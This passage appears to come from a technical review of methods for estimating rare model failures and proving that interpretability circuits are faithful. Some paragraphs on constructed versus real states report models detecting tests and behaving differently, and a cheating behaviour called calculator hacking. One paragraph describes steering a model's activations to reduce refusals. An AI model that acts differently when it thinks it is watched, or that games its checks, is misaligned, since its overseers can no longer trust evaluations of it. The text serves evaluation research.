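Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting on whole answers to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive text. Their method needs only a model's replies, so they could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it took as few as 200 evaluations. They used a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, which gave them a prompt distribution with known properties. The estimates changed substantially when they used a different second model, and they warn against reading the estimates as failure rates in real use.

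Another approach avoids sampling altogether. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Their method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. But they worked with untrained networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, so it is unclear whether the method will work on a trained language model.

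### Extrapolating from the worst scores

When no failure has occurred yet, the near-failures may show how quickly the risk is rising. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict the most dangerous of up to 90,000 queries from a test set of 100 to 1,000. For each query they measured the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model gives a particular harmful answer. They converted it to a score,

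ψ = −log(−log p),

and assumed that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

log Pr(ψ > x) = a·x + b.

Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, make this a reasonable assumption for many distributions. The paper fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended the line. The forecast for the worst of n queries is the value of x at which the left-hand side equals log(1/n).

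For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically off by a factor of 3,000 or more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

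Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, so their forecasts cover more queries, but not different kinds of queries. They also assume that the tail keeps its shape beyond the last observed point. Suppose that among 1,000 tests of a circuit, one in 100 has a disagreement above 2 nats and one in 1,000 has one above 3. A straight line through these points adds 1 nat each time the states become ten times rarer, so it predicts 6 nats at one in a million. Now suppose that one state in 100,000 involves a component outside the circuit and has a disagreement of 14 nats. The 1,000 tests have a 99% chance of including no such state, in which case the line would fit the observed scores but underestimate the one-in-a-million disagreement by 8 nats.

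### From model behaviour to circuit disagreement

All of these studies measure what a model or agent does, not how far a circuit departs from its model. To use the methods for circuits, researchers would have to replace the harmful output with an event such as "l(s) is at least 3 nats". Each test would then take one run of the model and one of the circuit, or many runs if l(s) is averaged over corrupted prompts.

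Disagreement is in some ways easier to estimate than failure. Uesato and colleagues rejected splitting because their agents either failed or did not, so no score showed which states were closer to failure. KL divergence is graded, so researchers can keep the worst tenth of states even when none of them is a serious failure. They can also compute its gradient with respect to the input, as Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods require. But neither property helps with a model that has one added unit for a single token, like model B in the previous section, because prompts that nearly contain the token have no more disagreement than any others.

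Researchers could replace the weaker agents with smaller circuits for the same behaviour, which disagree with the model more often. They could then use a predictor trained on these failures to choose states for testing the full-sized circuit. This assumes that the full-sized circuit fails on a similar but smaller set of states, which could be wrong if the smaller circuit has errors that cancel, because restoring one component would then create a new failure.

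Tail extrapolation would be the simplest to try, since it requires only a list of disagreements. One could check it directly on uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's million prompt pairs by fitting the line to 1,000 pairs, predicting the largest disagreement among the million, and comparing the prediction with the true maximum, which is 8.83 nats for the IOI circuit with the original pairing.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead keep the query fixed and estimate how often random sampling leads the model to a harmful answer. They make such answers more frequent by adding a vector to the model's activations that reduces refusals, then reweight each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This method is unnecessary for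 a single next token, because l(s) already compares the full probabilities. It could be useful when the state includes text the model has written, since the altered model would reach rare continuations much sooner. In long texts, however, the curse of horizon applies to these weights too, unless the two models are very similar.

### Testing one group of states at a time

A more direct approach is to decide which states matter, write examples of them, and report the circuit's faithfulness on those examples alone. The rule of three applies within each group as well as overall. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends using it this way in drug trials, for instance to bound the rate of a side effect in one age group. For circuits, multiplying each group's bound by the group's share of q and its harm, then adding the results, gives a bound on H(q).

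If there are many groups, some of the bounds will probably be false by chance. With 20 groups and a separate 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, each bound has to be 6/n instead of 3/n, so getting equally tight bounds takes twice as many tests per group.

Researchers should define the groups before they see the results. Otherwise they can redraw a boundary until the circuit looks good, for example by deciding that the commands on which it failed were not really deletions. They should also define each group by the state, not by what the model does in it. "Commands that would delete the only copy of a file" is a usable group. "Commands where the agent asked for confirmation" is not, because it excludes every case where the agent should have asked but did not. The set of solved chess puzzles had the same flaw.

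A single score for the group can still be high when a circuit misses the cases that matter. If the agent asks for confirmation on 297 of 300 deletions, a circuit that always predicts confirmation is right 99% of the time but misses all three dangerous cases. Reporting agreement separately for the model's right and wrong actions, as Zhang and colleagues did for the IOI circuit, would reveal these misses. The corrupted prompts should also include routine commands, because otherwise a circuit can pass without the components that detect a deletion.

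### Constructed states and real ones

Commands written for a test may differ from the ones the agent will receive. They tend to be shorter and clearer, with less history before them. Small differences can matter a great deal. When Angell and colleagues had another language model reword harmful queries without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. A circuit's disagreement may be less sensitive to wording, but 300 variations on one sentence still provide less evidence than 300 independent tests.

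Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's models showed signs of this at quite different rates in traditional evaluations and in real use. If a component is active only when the model classifies the situation as real, it may be inactive in every constructed state, and a circuit that omits it could pass any number of constructed tests.

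Williams and colleagues reduced the problem by taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing the last reply and everything after it, and having the new model write the next reply. The models' awareness of being tested was then close to its level in real use. They fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved after its release. Across this and two earlier releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. They predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when a rate changed by at least half. On the subset where a comparison was possible, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

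Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, where it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Using conversations from the earlier model instead of the new one mattered less. Without the environment differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for testing circuits on last year's conversations, though it concerns rates of misbehaviour and not disagreement. Environment differences would also be a smaller problem for circuits, because measuring disagreement on the next token requires only the stored text.

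Real conversations cannot replace constructed ones for the rarest states. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the upper bound that the rule of three gives after 100,000 conversations with no misbehaviour. That is still 30 times higher than one in a million. A compromise is to take real states and change only what makes them high-stakes. For example, an engineer could take a logged session in which the agent deleted a file that had a backup, and edit the record so that the backup no longer exists. The history, the formatting and the user's style would stay the same. Comparing the circuit's disagreement before and after the edit would also show whether the stakes themselves affect it.

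Wu and Hilton suggest another way to look for a model that behaves well only under test. They would choose a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under it. The same method could estimate the probability of a large disagreement, without anyone having to guess what real high-stakes states look like. But these probabilities could be extremely small. If each prompt is 20 tokens chosen uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, a failure that occurs on only one prompt has a probability of about 10^−94, while the rarest events in Wu and Hilton's experiments had a probability of 10^−9.

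## Guarantees that hold over a whole set of inputs

Three million clean tests can show, with 95% confidence, that a circuit fails on fewer than one state in a million, but they can't show that it never fails. A proof can do this for a stated set of states Z:

l(s) ≤ δ for every s in Z.

No probabilities appear in this statement. It covers a state that occurs once in a billion prompts as fully as a common one, and it still holds if an adversary picks the states, as long as they belong to Z. It gives no information about states outside Z. If a share m of the target distribution lies outside Z, and the disagreement can never exceed M, all we know is that

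L(q) ≤ (1 − m)·δ + m·M.

The second term is the uncovered part of L(q), which reweighting old tests cannot narrow either.

When Z is a short list of prompts, running the circuit and the model on each one proves whether they match across Z. Proving this is harder when Z is a continuous set, such as all the images that differ slightly from a given photograph.

### Proving that a circuit matches its model nearby

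Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits in image classifiers and accept only those that a verifier can prove faithful. They take a few reference images and let Z contain every image in which each pixel value is within ε of a reference image. A circuit is input-robust if

|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where f is the full model's output and f_C is the circuit's output with everything outside it held at fixed values. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each reference image x,

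|f_C(x, z) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Here the circuit runs on x, while the components outside it take the values they would have on z. The first property covers changes to the input, and the second covers changes to the values substituted outside the circuit.

Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full model and treat the pair as a single network. To check input robustness, they give both the same image z and ask whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. To check patching robustness, they run the full model on z and pass its activations to the copy of the circuit, which runs on x.

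The verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates what range of outputs a range of inputs can produce. Suppose a model computes ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(2x − 1) and a circuit keeps only the first term. At x = 0.5, the two agree exactly. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the missing term lies between 0 and 0.02. This proves that the circuit is never off by more than 0.02 in this range. Bounding the two outputs separately would give 0.4 to 0.6 for the circuit and 0.4 to 0.62 for the model, which would show only that they differ by at most 0.22. Pairing the model and circuit avoids this loss of precision because both receive the same x.

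In a larger network the calculated range may be too wide to settle the question. The verifier then splits the problem into cases and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. Hadad and colleagues allowed 45 seconds per query in most experiments. Their search starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the smaller circuit still passes. They compared this with the same search when it checked each smaller circuit on just three images.

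| Task | Components in the network | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Size of proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

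The proved circuits are all robust because the search accepts no others. Robustness required only about one to three extra components on average. The sampled search took under a third of a second, but three images are a weak test. Checking some altered images as well might have closed part of the gap in robustness.

The guarantee also depends on how agreement is measured. In the three classification tasks, the proofs cover only the score of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 (5 for traffic signs). A circuit can stay within that tolerance and still predict a different class, because the proofs don't constrain the other scores. Hadad and colleagues also tried a criterion that keeps the winning class ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, and 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits were robust under it.

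These neighbourhoods are tiny. On traffic signs ε was 0.001, and even the 0.015 used for CIFAR-10 is almost invisible to a person. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the proved circuit grew from about 16 neurons to 29 of 31, which is so much of the network that it explains very little.

Patching robustness, by contrast, becomes easier to satisfy as the neighbourhood shrinks. If ε were zero, every component outside the circuit would keep its normal value on x, so an empty circuit would pass. On MNIST, the proved circuit shrank from 23 neurons at ε = 0.05 to 11 at 0.005. At 0.01, it had 17 neurons, fewer than the 20 in circuits found by zero ablation. A patching proof with a small ε therefore shows that small variations outside the circuit do little harm, but the components there still make most of their normal contribution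 during the test. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by zero or mean ablation passed the same test, though the CIFAR-10 rates exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

Ablations can cancel each other, so that a circuit looks faithful until one of the missing components is restored. Requiring the circuit to be both input-robust and patching-robust could help. Hadad and colleagues prove that this requirement rules out the problem if the patching set includes the input set and any mixture of activations from different images in the patching set could also come from a single image in it. Under these conditions, their search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. The condition on mixtures will rarely hold exactly in a deep network, because earlier activations determine later ones.

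### Stability when someone edits the discovery set

The method in *Certified Circuits* gives a guarantee about the discovery data, not about the input to a finished circuit. It works with any discovery algorithm.

1. Delete each example in the dataset independently with probability p, and run discovery on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments) and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
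3. Keep a component if a statistical test shows that its probability of appearing is above a threshold τ. Reject it if its probability of being absent is above τ.
4. Abstain on all other components, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The guarantee works because random deletion can hide an edit. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. With probability p^r, the deletion step removes all the affected examples, and discovery sees the same data as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore change a component's probability of appearing by at most 1 − p^r. A component that started above τ keeps its majority if τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2, which gives a radius of

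r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋.

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, log 0.55 / log 0.9 is about 5.67, so the guarantee covers 5 edits. After 5 edits, the component still appears with probability at least 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54.

At 0.54 the component would no longer pass the 0.95 threshold, so someone who repeated the procedure on the edited data might abstain on it and get a different circuit. The researchers state their theorem for the circuit with the threshold, but their proof covers only the majority vote. It shows that no component can switch between majority support and majority rejection. This guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because the researchers estimate the probabilities by sampling.

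The main image experiments used a deletion probability of 0.6 and 50 images per class, which gives a radius of one edit. The language experiments reached radii of 8 to 59 edits. At a deletion probability of 0.99, each run keeps on average one prompt from a set of 100, so a component has to matter on almost any single prompt to win the vote. Stability does not imply faithfulness, since an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same useless circuit would be perfectly stable.

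The radius is far too small to cover a move to a different kind of data, where every example changes. The researchers measured transfer separately by finding circuits in the image classifier ResNet-101 and in GPT-2 small, then testing them on shifted data. In the table, sizes are shares of the network's channels or edges.

| Shifted test set | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit's accuracy (size) | Certified circuit's accuracy (size) |
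|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: photos that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C: blurred photos | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O: unfamiliar categories | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |
| IOI with distracting text | 98% | 99% (80%) | 100% (49%) |
| IOI-Hard with distracting text | 79% | 85% (30%) | 91% (30%) |
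| Greater-than with distracting text | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (0.8%) |

The certified circuits were at least as accurate as the ordinary ones in every case and usually much smaller. Part of this advantage could come from averaging over 1,000 runs, but on images the certified circuits also beat a simple majority vote over the same runs. For a vision transformer, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 percentage points. The table shows each circuit at the size that worked best on that test set, which nobody could choose without labelled target data.

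These accuracies are weak evidence of faithfulness. On ImageNet-A the certified circuits are right on 94% of images and the model on 7%, so they disagree on at least 87%. Each image circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would have scored 100%. As with S2 hacking, ablation can produce a circuit that performs the task better than its model. More relevantly, when the researchers repeated discovery on the shifted images, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than ordinary circuits did with theirs. ImageNet-O was an exception, with high variation for both methods.

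### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate a model is across all its possible inputs, using a mechanistic explanation to reduce the work. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations.

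The models find the largest number by attending most to it and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Because attention takes a weighted average of the numbers, a model that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on their combinations. For the input 5, 20, 63, 40, it is enough to check inputs that end in 40 and otherwise contain only 63, 40 and either 5 or 20. This cuts the work by a factor of four million, to about 2^25 operations, and still proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

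Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. One with 2^21 operations treated parts of the calculation separately and assumed their worst combination, even if no real input produces it. In effect, it set everything the explanation leaves out to the most harmful possible values. It proved an accuracy of at least 70.2%, but only 34.9% without a technique for handling one of these combinations more carefully. The bounds were tighter for models whose weights fitted the explanation more closely, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

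The main obstacle is that worst-case errors multiply. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst possible combination of the resulting small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. Deeper networks have many more matrices to combine.

Later work has extended the approach, but mostly on small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to combine two reorderings of five objects in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input, and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The team could not get a useful bound from two earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which is good evidence that those explanations were incomplete.

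Researchers still had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but reconstructs many layers from one shared set of features. In tests on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bounds were useful within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Penalizing these interactions during training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

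### Proofs for language models

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved several properties of a circuit that decides whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation in a model the size of GPT-2. The circuit has three edges and agrees with a simple written rule on all 1,280 prompts in the stated set. Its choice also stays the same if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01. The possible changes form a continuous set, so no finite list of tests could cover them all.

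To make this possible, Somani rebuilt the model by removing its layer normalisation, replacing attention heads with short programs and retraining the connections that read the programs' results. The proof therefore applies to the rebuilt circuit and does not explain how the original model closes quotations. Somani also found a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts. Attempts to extract small exact circuits without this rebuilding were less successful. Across three successive sets of prompts, sparse circuits were nearly exact but made errors beyond the data used to extract them. An exact circuit for closing brackets had to keep all 144 attention heads.

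Simplified components such as SAEs and transcoders raise the same question, because researchers fit them to a sample of activations. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested them on sentences with words replaced by synonyms. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the SAE's 20 most active features before and after a one-word change had a Jaccard index of 0.27. Some of this difference may accurately reflect changes in the model, since GPT-2's predicted next token also changed for 21% of these edits.

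Ladner and Althoff cover all combinations of synonyms by enclosing the embeddings of each word's synonyms in the smallest convex region that contains them. For a ten-word sentence with five choices per word, these regions together include all of the nearly 10 million versions, along with many points that correspond to no real word. They could not yet carry these regions through the whole model, so at each layer they built a region around activations from sampled sentences and proved a limit on how far the SAE or transcoder can depart from the model there. A synonym sentence that was not sampled could produce activations outside that region, where the limit does not apply.

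Training with the verifier reduced the proved bound for one GPT-2 SAE by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. Someone who uses these features to identify a dangerous request has no guarantee that a reworded request would activate the same ones.

### Describing dangerous states to a verifier

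Someone has to define Z before a proof can begin. Verifiers accept sets such as ranges of pixel values, regions of embeddings and finite lists. The set of commands that would delete the only copy of a file is hard to express in any of these forms. The commands vary in length and wording, and whether one belongs to the set may depend on a backup that the prompt doesn't mention. A region around one command's embeddings contains mostly points that match no text, and it excludes the same request with one extra word. A list of templates avoids both of these problems but covers only the wordings that someone thought of.

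Other dangerous sets are easy to define but too large to check one input at a time. A program can recognise the taxi model's deep-and-far states, but with two possible moves at each step, there are about 10^18 routes through the first 60 moves. A proof would have to treat large groups of routes alike, as Gross and colleagues did with their sequences of numbers, and this requires an accurate explanation of how the position signal weakens.

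When researchers can define the set of inputs, a proof has a clear advantage over sampling. For example, if the set includes model B's one special token, a successful proof would rule out a harmful response to that token, even if nobody had suspected or tested it.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that verified circuits and compact proofs are still limited to small models because the techniques are hard to scale. Hadad and colleagues reply that verifiers are improving quickly and that their method can use each new one, and they also suggest developing probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a language model one block at a time, by showing that each block's outputs stay inside the region assumed for the next block. For the SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2, their current region is about five times too small, but they expect longer computation, larger regions and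 retraining to help. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical errors, which would be easier to scale but would no longer be guarantees. The procedure in *Certified Circuits* already runs on standard models, and storing each image's scores lets 1,000 discovery runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one. This efficiency is possible because the guarantee concerns which components the algorithm selects, which doesn't require proving how the network behaves on new inputs.

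Faster verifiers would allow larger models and wider neighbourhoods, but people would still have to decide which commands count as dangerous. Combining a proof with sampling is a partial answer. If Z were broad enough to contain all of 100,000 commands drawn independently from q, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that less than 0.003% of commands from q fall outside Z. The average disagreement would then be at most δ + 0.00003·M. A set of 1,280 prompts about quotation marks is much too narrow for this, and even with a broad enough Z, the commands outside it could still include the most harmful ones.
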